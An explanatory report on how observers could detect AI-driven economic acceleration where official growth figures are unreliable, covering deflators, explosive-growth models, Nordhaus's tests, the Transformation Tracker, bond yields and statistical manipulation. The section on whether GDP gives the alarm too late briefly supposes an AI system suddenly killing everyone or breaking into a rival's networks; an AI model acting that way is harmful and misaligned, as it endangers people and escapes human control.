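# Detecting AI-driven economic growth when official statistics cannot be trusted

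## Why growth may have to be measured from outside

Economic growth is the increase, from one year to the next, in the quantity of goods and services that a country produces. The usual measure is real gross domestic product (GDP), which national statistical offices compile and outsiders mostly accept. Some researchers think that AI able to do most human work would raise growth from today's normal 2 or 3 percent a year to something like 20 or 30 percent. Others expect a modest gain spread over decades. Observers can use official growth figures to find out which view is right only where a statistical office is able and willing to publish accurate ones. Elsewhere they have to estimate growth from evidence available abroad, such as satellite images, trade records, electricity use and shipments of computer chips.

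### How a growth rate comes about

GDP is the monetary value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period. Callen's *Gross Domestic Product*, written for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), explains that statisticians can calculate it by adding up what final buyers spend, the incomes that production generates, or the value added at each stage of production. Value added is a producer's sales minus what it paid other producers for inputs. Suppose a miller with no purchased inputs sells flour to a baker for 40, and the baker sells the bread for 100. The miller's value added is 40 and the baker's is 60. The total is 100, the price of the bread, so the flour is counted only once.

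That sum is in current prices ("nominal"), so it rises when prices rise even if nobody bakes an extra loaf. To get at quantities, statisticians divide by a deflator, a price index for the whole economy:

real GDP growth = (1 + nominal GDP growth) / (1 + deflator growth) − 1

For small rates, real growth is roughly nominal growth minus inflation. If nominal GDP goes from 100 to 110 in a year when prices actually rise by 8 percent, real growth is 1.10/1.08 − 1, or 1.9 percent. If the statistical office puts inflation at 6 percent, it will report 1.10/1.06 − 1, or 3.8 percent. Reported growth is then about twice the true rate, even if every sale in the accounts is genuine. The error accumulates, so after ten such years official real GDP is about a fifth above its true level.

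Russia's wartime figures may contain an error of this kind. Official growth rates put Russian GDP about 7.3 percentage points above its 2021 level. *Russian GDP in Question* (2026), a post on the economics blog Econbrowser, recalculates GDP with a higher, independent estimate of inflation and puts it about 1.5 points below that level. The post stresses that any Russian deflator is very uncertain, and its only confident conclusion is that true growth was lower than reported.

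A bad deflator is one of many faults that can keep an AI-driven acceleration out of the official growth figure, and these faults have three origins. An office with weak statistical capacity surveys too few firms too rarely, so it can miss a new, fast-growing industry for years. A government may manipulate the figure or stop publishing it, either to look stronger than it is or to hide a new strength. Accounting rules can also keep AI output out of GDP even when the office is competent and honest, because firms buy most AI services as inputs and price indexes capture little of the services' rapid improvement.

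Most countries follow the same international accounting standard, so the accounting problem also affects countries with reliable statistics. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate that quality-adjusted American AI output grew by more than 2,000 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, while American GDP growth stayed moderate.

### Why AI might speed up growth

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, written for the AI research group Epoch AI, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) review the arguments about whether AI could cause explosive growth. They note that a country can turn part of this year's output into more machines and buildings next year, but cannot turn it into more workers. AI that could do the workers' jobs would remove that limit, and they see three ways this could lead to explosive growth.

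One way AI could accelerate growth is through research. Let output be Y = A·K^β, where K is the stock of machines, including the AI that has taken over from workers, and A is the level of technology. More output funds more research, which raises A and so raises output again, though ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. In the model, growth keeps accelerating if β plus the returns to research exceeds 1. The best available estimate of those returns, for the United States, is about 0.32, so β need only exceed 0.68, which means that doubling the machines has to raise output by a little over 60 percent. Two identical factories ought to make twice as much as one, which would put β at 1, so the condition is easy to meet unless something other than machines runs short.

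AI research is a narrower case of the same loop. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) centers on a number r, which is above 1 when the growth of automated research labor outweighs the rising difficulty of further progress. Estimates of r from past AI progress range from 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed in that range after AI research was fully automated, and nothing else slowed progress, AI would improve ten times faster within about a year and a half. Current systems have not reached the threshold for this, though the newest are probably getting close. Faster AI progress would not immediately speed up GDP growth, since firms would first have to put the better systems to work.

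In Erdil and Besiroglu's next argument, growth comes from using the output of machines to buy more machines, and no new technology is needed. Suppose an AI system that replaces one worker costs c dollars, and the economy saves and invests a share s of its output. They calculate that growth exceeds 30 percent a year if c is below 150,000 × s^(10/7). Using one common estimate of the computation a human brain performs, and 2023 chip prices, they put c at about $15,000. A saving rate of 20 percent, which is ordinary for a Western country, is then enough. But estimates of the brain's computation vary widely, and one ten times higher would raise c to $150,000, so the economy would have to invest everything it produced. If chip prices halve every two and a half years, as Erdil and Besiroglu assume, c would fall back to $15,000 in about eight years. However, they leave out the cost of robots, and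 nobody knows how large that will be.

The remaining route is a single large jump. If humans keep a share f of all tasks and machines do the rest in almost unlimited quantity, human workers crowd into the remaining tasks and output rises by a factor of f^((1−ρ)/ρ). Here ρ is a negative number, and the further it is below zero, the more a shortage in one task holds back the others. With f at 10 percent and ρ at −1, output rises a hundredfold. Whether that counts as explosive depends on how long it takes, since a hundredfold rise averages about 31 percent a year over 17 years but less than 10 percent over 50. Erdil and Besiroglu trust this argument least of the three, partly because an almost unlimited quantity of machine work is a generous assumption given the supply of chips.

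### Why others expect bottlenecks

The same formula can also support the sceptics' case. If f is 25 percent and ρ is −2, output rises only eightfold, and growth would average 30 percent a year only if that rise happened within about eight years. A large f could result if regulators forbid AI in some jobs, unreliable systems need human supervision, or customers insist on a human teacher or therapist. Shortages of land or energy, or the time it takes to build things, could also limit output, whatever AI can do.

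Erdil and Besiroglu judge each of nine such objections unlikely, or very unlikely, to block explosive growth by itself. On energy, for instance, they note that the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times the energy humanity now uses. Still, they give explosive growth this century only about a 50% chance, assuming AI comes to automate nearly all work. The objections could block it in combination, and economists would be applying the models to economies far beyond any on which they have tested them.

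Other economists give the bottlenecks much more weight. Jones (2026), in *AI and Our Economic Future*, observes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build a growth model around such "weak links". Every task in it is essential, so even if machines did all tasks but one without limit, the last task would still limit output. They fit the model to American data and project growth. In their projections, if AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches just 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but only around 2060. These numbers are preliminary, and they rely on a language model's estimates of which tasks firms automated and when.

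Despite their different numbers, the two accounts disagree mostly about how long growth stays slow. In both, growth takes off once machines can do the last essential tasks, and the gains come late. Erdil and Besiroglu show that if firms automate a constant share of tasks each year, growth is slow at first and extremely fast towards the end. Several years of ordinary growth would fit either view, so an outside observer would struggle to tell which is right.

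One of the nine objections is that explosive growth might occur without appearing in GDP. Erdil and Besiroglu think this unlikely, because GDP revisions in the United States and other rich countries show no systematic bias and they expect statistical agencies' budgets to grow with the economy. That may be fair for rich countries. But they define explosive growth as world output rising more than 30 percent above its previous peak within a year, as measured by agencies working in conditions at least as good as those in today's leading economies. This definition assumes away the problem for countries with underfunded statistical offices or governments that want a particular number. Small revisions also don't prove much about accuracy, since a first estimate and a later one can share the same faulty deflator.

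### The growth rates at stake

American growth has averaged roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, according to Jones. The IMF's October 2026 forecasts put 2026 growth at 2.1 percent for the advanced economies, 3.1 percent for the world and 4.5 percent for China, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). Predictions of AI's effect vary enormously. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites a study by the economist Daron Acemoglu that implies AI will add about 0.12 percentage points a year for a decade, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's suggestion of 30 percent growth or more by the end of the 2020s. Most economists are closer to Acemoglu. Those surveyed for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* gave a 14 percent chance to exceptionally rapid AI progress, the only scenario in which they expected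 major increases in GDP growth.

| Growth per year | Example | Years for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1% | Advanced economies, 2026 forecast | 33 |
| 2.5% | United States by 2075, if automation follows its historical pattern (Jones and Tonetti) | 28 |
| 4.5% | China, 2026 forecast | 16 |
| 10% | China during its fastest decades | 7 |
| 30% | Explosive growth | under 3 |

A deflator error of two percentage points is many times larger than the entire effect Acemoglu estimates, and it could falsely show or conceal a doubling of growth in an advanced economy. It could not conceal explosive growth, because to make 30 percent look like 5, a statistical office would have to overstate inflation by about 24 percentage points every year, which shoppers and foreign traders would notice. A government trying to hide such growth would do better to withhold the figures. An outside observer would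 therefore have the most trouble with increases in the middle range, such as a country's growth rising from 4 percent to 7.

### Who needs to know

Forecasters need the true growth rate because their forecasts start from it. The Stockholm Institute of Transition Economics' *The Russian Economy in the Fog of War* (2024) criticizes international financial institutions for basing forecasts on Russian official numbers with little comment on their credibility. Central banks have a more immediate need for accurate growth rates, including those of trading partners. If a central bank misses a real increase in what the economy can supply, it will mistake strong spending for overheating and keep interest rates too high. If it believes supply has grown when it hasn't, it will keep rates too low and cause inflation.

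Foreign governments want to know what a rival can afford. Sweden's government commissioned the Stockholm report for that reason, and IntelliNews' *Swedish intelligence says Russia disguises economic strain from war, sanctions* reports that Swedish intelligence puts Russian inflation nearer to 15 percent, well above the official rate. Errors in both directions have already done harm in Russia's case. People who trusted the official growth rates concluded that sanctions were useless, while some Western policy makers were too sure that the economy was about to collapse. Such errors would matter more with AI, because a country growing at 20 percent a year doubles its resources, including military ones, in under four years. A government that missed this growth would have little time to respond, and one that wrongly believed a rival was growing this fast might rush its own AI development to catch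 up.

The same goes for the parties to an agreement limiting AI, if states ever conclude one. Unexplained growth could be a sign that a member is running far more AI than it has declared. If the other members miss that growth, the violator keeps its lead. They may also detect growth that isn't there, accuse a member that has kept its word, and lose the agreement as a result. Checks of this kind take years to set up. Korinek and McKelvey make that point about official statistics on AI, and argue for starting while the sector is still small.

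## Deciding what would count as an acceleration

An observer who does not decide beforehand how much growth must speed up to count as an acceleration will always find something to report, because some indicator is rising in any given year. Three numerical hypotheses cover most of the disagreement. Let g be the growth rate a country would have without AI.

- No change: growth stays at g, or so close to it that nobody could tell the difference.
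- Moderate rise: growth settles about one percentage point above g.
- Explosive growth: growth reaches 20 percent a year or more, whatever g was.

For a country where g is 4 percent, these mean growth of 4, 5 and at least 20 percent a year. After ten years its economy would be 1.5, 1.6 or more than 6 times its starting size.

Published predictions fit these hypotheses fairly well. Acemoglu's estimate is too small to detect, so it counts in practice as no change. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* converts a prediction of 7 percent more output after ten years into 0.68 percentage points a year, which is near the moderate rise. It also includes a scenario in which growth climbs from 2 to 18 percent by 2045, which is close to explosive. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, cite a stricter threshold of 30 percent for explosive growth,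 which Erdil and Besiroglu also use. The lower threshold of 20 percent suits an outside observer better, since an observer using rough methods could hardly distinguish 20 percent from 30 but should easily distinguish either from 5.

Nobody observes g, which makes it difficult to work with. China's growth has been slowing for more than a decade. If it would otherwise fall from 4.5 to 3.5 percent but instead holds steady, AI is adding a full point even though the growth rate hasn't changed. Each hypothesis describes a period of some years, and a country can move from one to the next. A rise in growth of four or five points would rule out the first two hypotheses, and the country would probably be moving toward the third.

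### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus proposed tests for something close to the explosive hypothesis. He defined a "singularity" as a boundary beyond which improvements in information technology make economic growth rise rapidly, and he hoped the tests would provide a "running scoreboard".

They follow from one question, which is how easily information can replace everything else that production needs. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, firms can replace scarce workers and materials with ever cheaper computing, and computing takes over. If it is below 1, the scarce inputs hold everything back and better computers eventually stop mattering. The incomes of capital and labor reveal which case applies:

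capital income / labor income = constant × (effective capital per worker)^ρ, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

This is the same ρ as in Erdil and Besiroglu's formula for the one-off jump, where it was negative. According to Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, Nordhaus's simulation sets σ at 1.25, so ρ is 0.2. Suppose capital receives 40 percent of income and effective capital per worker then rises tenfold. The ratio of capital to labor income rises by a factor of 10^0.2, or 1.6, and capital's share rises to 51 percent. With σ at 0.8, the same tenfold increase would cut the share to 27 percent. Growth in the simulation keeps accelerating even though technology improves at a constant 10 percent a year.

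*Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary of the version published in 2021, lists US results for six tests. If a singularity were near, productivity and wages would have been growing at an increasing rate, but growth in both was slowing. Capital goods would have become very cheap, but outside computers their prices were falling only slowly. The ratio of capital to output would have been rising, but it was falling slightly. The other two tests did point toward a singularity, since capital's share of income and information equipment's share of the capital stock were both rising. At their current pace, though, each would take a century or more to become dominant. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

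The estimate of a century is the weakest part of this conclusion because it assumes that the shares keep rising at the same speed, while the hypothesis being tested is that things speed up. The other four results are harder to dismiss, but they show only that the process had not begun when the data ended.

Nordhaus also checked whether consumers might cause rapid growth by spending a growing share of their money on the goods that improve fastest. American data on 89 kinds of consumption, going back to 1929, showed that people instead tended to spend a smaller share of their budgets on goods that became relatively cheaper. That supports the bottleneck view, because spending then drifts towards whatever machines do badly.

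### The Transformation Tracker

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) describes the Transformation Tracker, a scoreboard that applies this approach to the United States with 12 indicators and monthly updates. The lab's list of Nordhaus's tests includes the substitutability of capital for labor and the growth that standard accounts miss, instead of the capital prices and wages in the list above. Of the tests on its list, the lab kept productivity growth, capital's share of income and the information share of capital, and dropped the other three.

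The lab dropped substitutability because nobody can produce timely and consistent estimates of σ. It dropped productivity growth outside the accounts for a similar reason, although it hopes to add it later. It objects to the capital-output ratio because the ratio could move in either direction. Nordhaus expected it to rise, but an economy that invests a fifth of its output and grows by 30 percent a year through accumulation alone can have a capital stock of at most 0.2/0.3, or two thirds of a year's output, compared with about three years' output in rich countries today. The ratio might therefore rise while firms accumulate machines and then fall steeply once growth takes off, so either a rise or a fall could count as evidence.

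To judge whether an indicator has moved unusually far, the lab fits a straight line to its values up to 2019, in most cases starting in 1997:

x(t) = a + b·t + u(t), where u(t) = φ₁·u(t−1) + … + φₚ·u(t−p) + e(t)

Here u is the distance from the line and e is random noise. The φ terms account for good years tending to follow good years. Without them, an ordinary boom would look like a break in the trend. For shares such as capital's share of income, the lab first converts the share s into ln(s/(1−s)), which has no upper or lower limit.

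A computer then generates an artificial history from the fitted line and its errors, fits a new line to that history, and simulates the years after 2019. Repeating this many times (a bootstrap) produces a range of values that the indicator might take if nothing had changed. The range accounts for uncertainty about the line itself. The lab compares the indicator's average over the latest year with this range. A value at or below the 20th percentile counts as contradictory evidence, one between the 20th and 80th as neutral, one from the 80th up to the 95th as mild evidence, and one at the 95th or above as strong evidence.

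In the 1 July 2026 reading, two indicators gave strong evidence, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral. Output growth and both of the lab's measures of productivity growth were neutral. The lab saw no decisive evidence of a transformation.

By luck alone, about 2.4 of 12 indicators should land at or above the 80th percentile. Six did, and none was contradictory. If the indicators were independent, that would happen only about 2 percent of the time, but several of them measure nearly the same thing. The simulations also center on the trend line's value in 2010 and do not extend its slope. A share that has risen by 0.3 points every year since 1997 would be almost five points above its 2010 level by 2026 and could score as strong evidence without having accelerated. The lab chose this design because it counts a persistent trend as evidence. Both strong readings, for capital's share of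 income and for software and research as a share of business assets, are continuations of old upward trends.

The neutral reading for output growth rules out little besides explosive growth. Suppose annual growth averages 2.5 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The 80th percentile is then about 3.8 percent. If AI raised the average to 3.5 percent, the indicator would still read neutral or lower in more than half of all years. Telling the first two hypotheses apart takes many years of data or several kinds of evidence.

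### What interest rates could reveal

One of the 12 indicators looks forward, and it could in principle give warning before growth changes. Suppose people come to believe that they will be much richer in ten years. An extra dollar will be worth less to them then than now, so they want to save less and borrow more. Lenders become scarce, and the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) rises until enough people are willing to lend. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, start from the simplest formula for this, the Ramsey rule:

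real interest rate = impatience + expected consumption growth / flexibility

Impatience is the extra return people want for waiting. Flexibility is how readily they move spending from one year to another when interest rates change. With impatience at 1 percent and flexibility at 1, expected growth of 1 percent implies a real interest rate of 2 percent, and growth of 30 percent implies 31 percent. At these values, the moderate rise in growth would add one point to the rate. Across the range of flexibility values economists use, it would add between half a point and five points.

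The prospect of explosive growth would raise real interest rates even if investors were not certain of it. If they saw a 10 percent chance of 30 percent growth in some future year and otherwise expected 2 percent, the same assumptions would put the real rate for that year at 5.3 percent instead of 3.0. The rate would also rise if they feared that AI might kill everyone, because they would have less reason to save. A high rate could therefore come from either belief.

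The historical evidence supports the rule, though not conclusively. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher yields on inflation-linked bonds tended to precede faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years, but those periods overlap, so there are fewer independent cases than there seem to be. In their original post in early 2023, Chow and colleagues observed that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They argued that either transformative AI was decades away or investors were badly underestimating it.

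Later evidence has made bond yields harder to interpret. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined American government bond yields before and after 30 major model releases by leading AI companies between November 2022 and December 2025. By the Ramsey rule, yields should rise when AI turns out better than expected. Instead, long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Andrews and Farboodi compared the falls with those around 5,000 sets of randomly chosen dates and corrected for testing many bonds at once. Chance would produce a result like the one for all 30 releases about 4 percent of the time when measured over 15 trading days on each side of a release, and 13 percent when measured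 over 30, so the evidence is not overwhelming.

Taken literally, the standard model implies that each release lowered investors' expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points, and that all 30 releases together lowered it by about 1.5 points. Alternatively, investors may have come to think that extinction or total abundance was less likely. It would be strange if three years of rapid progress had made investors so much gloomier about growth, and Andrews and Farboodi look for other explanations.

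Several of these concern who gets the money. If AI enriches the owners of AI companies while the people who buy safe bonds expect to lose income, those people will save more, and yields will fall even though the economy grows faster. In a model of this kind by the economist Caleb Maresca, growth jumps from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to almost zero (the abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026). Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), finds the opposite effect. It assumes that households will control AI labor in proportion to their wealth, which pushes one-year rates up to 10 to 16 percent before the AI arrives. So whether AI raises or lowers interest rates depends on assumptions about distribution that nobody can check yet.

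Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest instead that faster growth would lower the yield on American government debt by making it safer. If so, the price of insurance against an American default should have fallen around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear movement. Another puzzle is that, in Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), yields fall after releases of models that companies keep to themselves but rise after releases of models that anyone can download.

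The theory also has gaps. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the type of growth matters. If growth brings new goods, and not just more of the old ones, an extra dollar may stay valuable however rich people become, so they would have no reason to save less. Chow and colleagues accept this exception and add that uncertainty about growth can lower rates. They also note that if people judged their spending only against other people's, faster growth for everyone would leave rates unchanged.

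Other financial signals are also hard to interpret. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) treats the $380 billion that the five largest American technology firms invested in 2025 as a bet on rapid growth, because the firms risk bankruptcy if profits don't grow to match. But managers can be wrong, and their bet reveals little about what other investors expect. High share prices are ambiguous too. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), which AI agents largely wrote from Chen's outline, models investors who buy AI shares as insurance against losing their own incomes to AI. In this model, a 1 percent yearly chance of such an event is enough to make the price-dividend ratio of AI shares roughly twice that of other shares.

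All of this concerns the United States, which has the largest and freest bond market in the world. The test fails where capital markets are closed. If a government caps the interest on deposits, tells banks to buy its bonds and stops savers from moving money abroad, it can roughly set the yield itself. Savers who expected 20 percent growth would try to borrow and spend, but banks would ration the loans and the yield would hardly move. Foreign investors could not correct the yield either, because the same rules keep most of them out.

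Many countries issue no inflation-linked bonds, and where they exist, a false inflation figure distorts their yields. Suppose investors want a true real return of 2 percent and know that official figures understate inflation by three points. They will demand a yield of 5 percent on bonds that compensate them only for official inflation, and a careless observer would mistake the extra three points for optimism about growth. Default risk is another source of error. Chow and colleagues estimate it from the price of default insurance. If the insurance costs 1 percent of the debt per year, their formula gives a 22 percent chance of default within ten years, which means subtracting about 2.5 points from the annual yield. A simpler method subtracts only the 1 percent. The 1.5-point difference between the methods exceeds the whole moderate rise.

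Opening the market would solve only part of the problem. Foreign money would then flow in whenever local interest rates were high, so a small country's rates would depend heavily on what investors expect of the world economy.

### Four routes to faster growth

AI could raise a country's growth in several ways. Some would leave traces that can be seen abroad or from space, and others would leave traces only in the country's own accounts.

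| Route | How it raises output | Traces visible from outside | Traces in honest national accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-center investment | Firms build and equip computing sites | Construction on satellite images, imports of chips and electrical equipment, electricity demand near the sites | Higher investment, partly offset by imports; a larger information share of equipment |
| Cheaper services | Firms and households use AI for work that people used to sell | Heavy use of AI services, falling prices for services sold abroad; little change in freight, lights or fuel | Falling service prices, lower labor share; much of the gain may be missing |
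| Automated research | AI speeds up the discovery of better products and methods | Growing computing capacity, a faster stream of new products and patents | Rising productivity growth, after a delay |
| Robots and factories | Machines produce more machines with few workers | More freight, electricity, metal imports and factory building, brighter lights, cheaper exports | Rapid output growth, with capital's share of manufacturing income approaching 100 percent |

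Of the ways AI could raise growth, data-center investment is the easiest to see and probably the least lasting. If this spending rises by 1 percent of GDP each year and half of the increase goes to imported equipment, it adds about half a percentage point to annual growth. Once the spending levels off, even at a very high level, it stops adding to growth, because growth is the change in GDP. Any further contribution has to come from what the data centers produce.

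Cheaper services are likely to be the main source of a moderate rise, and they are the hardest to detect. An accounting firm that does twice the work with the same staff burns no more fuel and ships no goods. The extra output might be visible abroad if the country began to export many more services, or to export them at lower prices. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest tracking a country's export prices relative to its import prices because AI could make knowledge-intensive exports cheap compared with raw materials.

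Automated research would affect growth late, through the other routes. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) surveys work finding that automating AI research alone would cause explosive growth only under demanding conditions. Robots and factories would affect growth sooner and directly. An economy that doubled every three years by making physical goods would almost certainly consume far more metal and power, so a government would find this growth very difficult to hide. If a country's measured growth takes off while its freight and electricity use stay flat, it has either grown through services or invented the figures.

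### Which indicators work without honest accounts

The Transformation Tracker relies on American statistics throughout. For a country whose national accounts an observer doesn't trust, the 12 indicators divide roughly as follows.

| Indicator | US evidence, 1 July 2026 | Usable without honest national accounts? |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity generation | Mild | Yes, by observing power plants and fuel supplies |
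| Primary energy consumption | Neutral | Mostly, from fuel production and trade |
| Real interest rate | Mild | Only where bonds trade freely |
| Output growth | Neutral | As an estimate, from lights and activity data |
| Labor productivity growth | Neutral | As an estimate, given a credible count of hours worked |
| Information equipment as a share of all equipment | Mild | In part, from partner-country trade data |
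| Total factor productivity growth | Neutral | No |
| Capital share of income | Strong | No |
| Capital share along the electronics supply chain | Neutral | No |
| Highest such share in any industry | Neutral | No |
| Software as a share of software and research assets | Mild | No |
| Software and research as a share of business assets | Strong | No |

Total factor productivity is the part of output growth that more workers and more capital do not explain, so measuring it requires good figures for output, labor and capital. The supply-chain indicators measure how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to owners of capital, including those who own its suppliers and their suppliers. At 100 percent, machines would be reproducing themselves without human labor. This share would be an excellent signal of the robot route, but calculating it requires detailed tables of what every industry buys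 from every other.

An outsider cannot compute either of the two indicators that gave strong evidence in the United States. Of the two that are easiest to observe from outside, electricity grew slightly faster than usual and total energy use did not. An outside version of the tracker would therefore have to replace the official growth rate with estimates of output growth, and the missing shares with direct counts of chips, power and AI use.

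### Whether GDP gives the alarm too late

Some people who study the dangers of AI think growth is the wrong thing to watch, because the decisive events could come before it changes. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects growth to stay at about 5 percent a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. Even without a sudden catastrophe, the danger could come first, because better AI takes years to raise a country's output while firms put it to work. Meanwhile, a single very capable system, too expensive for ordinary business use, might be enough to win a political struggle or break into a rival's networks. A government might also keep its best AI for military use, so that the most dangerous system in the world added almost nothing to GDP.

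This has some historical support. By 1700 European states ruled most of the Americas, yet world output was growing by less than half a percent a year, so someone waiting for a jump in world growth would have missed the conquest. The usual reply is to watch the leading country instead of the world average. Common estimates put Britain's population growth between 1500 and 1700 at 0.4 percent a year, more than twice the world rate and nearly three times Britain's rate over the previous five centuries. An observer there could therefore have seen that something had changed.

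Others expect a gradual transition with ample warning. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has predicted that world output will double within four years before it first doubles within one. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 percent a year, so explosive growth would be obvious for some time before the fastest phase. We would get this warning only if companies put each generation of AI to use before the next one arrives, which becomes less likely the faster AI improves.

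The Stanford lab chose direct measures of economic impact over earlier but more speculative signals, accepting that the direct measures lag. That is reasonable when monitoring a country that publishes good statistics and whose AI companies sell what they build. It is riskier when monitoring a closed rival that reserves its best systems for the state. Growth would still indicate how many resources the rival commands, but signs of danger would appear sooner in its computing capacity.

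## Judging how far official figures can be trusted

National accounts link hundreds of series, so a government that changes one number usually makes it inconsistent with others, and observers abroad can look for the inconsistency. Honest statistical offices with poor data also produce inconsistencies, so it makes sense to find out who gains from a wrong figure, then whether the office can count properly and resist pressure, and only then to test the numbers. The result is a grade for how much weight the official growth rate deserves.

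### Who gains from a wrong figure

Growth targets are the most common reason for officials to overstate GDP growth. In China, higher levels of government appoint the officials below them and judge them partly on GDP growth, so mayors who want promotion have a reason to report high figures. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) compared the GDP that 292 Chinese cities reported between 2011 and 2019 with GDP inferred from night-time lights. On average, the cities overstated their growth by 2.3 percentage points. When cities began to publish economic news on the social media platform WeChat, overstatement fell where residents often sued the government or posted complaints, but rose elsewhere.

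The national government has its own motives for reporting strong growth. *The Strategic Logic of China's Economic Data* (2025), by Rhodium Group, a research firm that has long been among the harshest critics of Chinese data, argues that a strong growth figure attracts foreign capital, discourages citizens from moving savings abroad and strengthens China's hand in negotiations. Rhodium doubts that the leadership keeps a true figure for itself, because compiling full accounts twice would take too much work. If Rhodium is right, the leadership doesn't know how large the error is either.

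In June 2026 the Communist Party's discipline commission published three cases of local falsification, each with a different motive. In one, the city of Nanning wanted to make its revenue look healthy. *Just how far are China's local officials going in falsifying performance data?* (Wei, 2026) reports that the city put prices of up to 500 million yuan on 15 plots of land that three state-owned companies had already received for free. The companies paid, and the city booked the money as revenue and then returned it as compensation. It used one plot as many as 18 times. The scheme added 2.83 billion yuan (about $417 million) to the city's revenue for 2024. In another case, a district of Jiuquan obtained 56 million yuan from the central government by describing a landscaping project as flood control.

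According to the commission's notice, printed in CCTV News' *中央通报政绩观偏差问题，3地被点名* (2026), Xiaoshan, a district of Hangzhou, falsely reported in December 2024 that two of its financing companies had cleared their hidden debts. Trivium China (2026) explains that Beijing had ordered the most indebted financing companies to pay off their hidden debts by June 2027, and that state auditors found 6 percent of the companies they surveyed pretending to have done so.

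None of these cases involves a GDP figure, so they are evidence about reporting habits rather than growth. Earlier cases come closer because they involve company reports, which statisticians use to calculate GDP. Caixin Global's *Five Regions Caught Telling Companies to Cook Their Books* (2018) describes a county in Inner Mongolia that rewarded companies for reporting false data, and a district of Tianjin that asked for figures from firms that had suspended operations.

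The incentive to exaggerate can also reverse. Xinhua's *Sacrificing environment for economic growth, official draws scrutiny* (2026) describes a party campaign, launched in February 2026, against officials who chase short-term results. An official who fears punishment for reckless building has a reason to report less of it. Poor countries may always have had an incentive to understate their income, since the World Bank reserves its cheapest loans for countries below an income threshold. Elections create a temporary motive to exaggerate, so an observer should check whether good figures published before a vote are later revised down.

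### Whether the office can count and can refuse

The World Bank scores national statistical systems from 0 to 100 on areas including their surveys, censuses and published data. IMF staff rate a country's data from A down to D on how adequate they are for the IMF's yearly review of its economy. Both ratings mainly measure capacity, so a skilled office that obeys its government could outscore a poor but honest one.

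Weak statistical capacity alone can hide a new industry for decades. In 2014 Nigeria replaced the 1990 base year in its national accounts, and its estimate of 2013 GDP rose by 89 percent. The telephone industry's measured share of the economy went from under 1 percent to almost 9 percent, because the old accounts gave little weight to a business that had barely existed in 1990.

A statistics office's independence depends on who can appoint and dismiss its head, and whether ministers can change figures before publication. On 1 August 2025 President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours after the bureau reported weak hiring and cut its earlier figures for May and June by 258,000 jobs. Trump said, without evidence, that someone had rigged the numbers. In September the bureau nevertheless published an estimate that the country had 911,000 fewer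 jobs in March 2025 than previously reported, which is good evidence that it was still doing its work honestly.

A government shutdown then stopped the surveys in October and half of November. The United States has no unemployment rate for October 2025, the first gap since the series began in 1948, and its third-quarter GDP came out almost two months late. The bureau also collected too few October prices to calculate a normal index. Its method in effect assumed that rents had not risen that month, which held measured inflation down for some time afterwards. All this made American growth harder to measure, though none of it was manipulation. Trump's first nominee to run the bureau withdrew, and in January 2026 Trump nominated Brett Matsumoto, a bureau economist. The lasting damage is that any future head knows an unwelcome number can get them fired. Rhodium Group adds that the dismissal makes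 it easier for Beijing to argue that all statistics are political.

### Growth that is too smooth

Real economies are bumpy, so a growth rate that barely moves is suspicious. To show that it is wrong, though, an observer needs a measure of real income that does not pass through the official price index, and household budgets supply one. As people get richer, they spend a smaller share of their money on food:

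food share = a − b × ln(spending / prices)

Economists call this an Engel curve. They can estimate b by comparing rich and poor households in the same year, when both face roughly the same prices. Suppose b is 0.15 and official figures put real spending growth at 8 percent a year for five years. The food share should then fall by 5.8 percentage points. If it falls by only 3.6, real spending grew by about 4.9 percent a year, and the official price index understated inflation by about 3 percentage points a year.

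Nakamura, Steinsson and Liu (2014), in *Are Chinese Growth and Inflation Too Smooth?*, applied this method to China and concluded that official statistics were a smoothed version of reality. They estimated that in the 2000s inflation was higher and consumption growth lower than reported. They found the opposite for the low-inflation 1990s, when official figures understated growth. Narrower categories, such as the share of food spending that goes on grain, gave similar patterns. The method covers only consumption, and changing tastes or a jump in food prices can distort its results. It also cannot distinguish manipulation from an honest but inaccurate price index. But it might detect AI gains that a price index misses, since households that became richer than the accounts record would cut their food share faster than official growth predicts.

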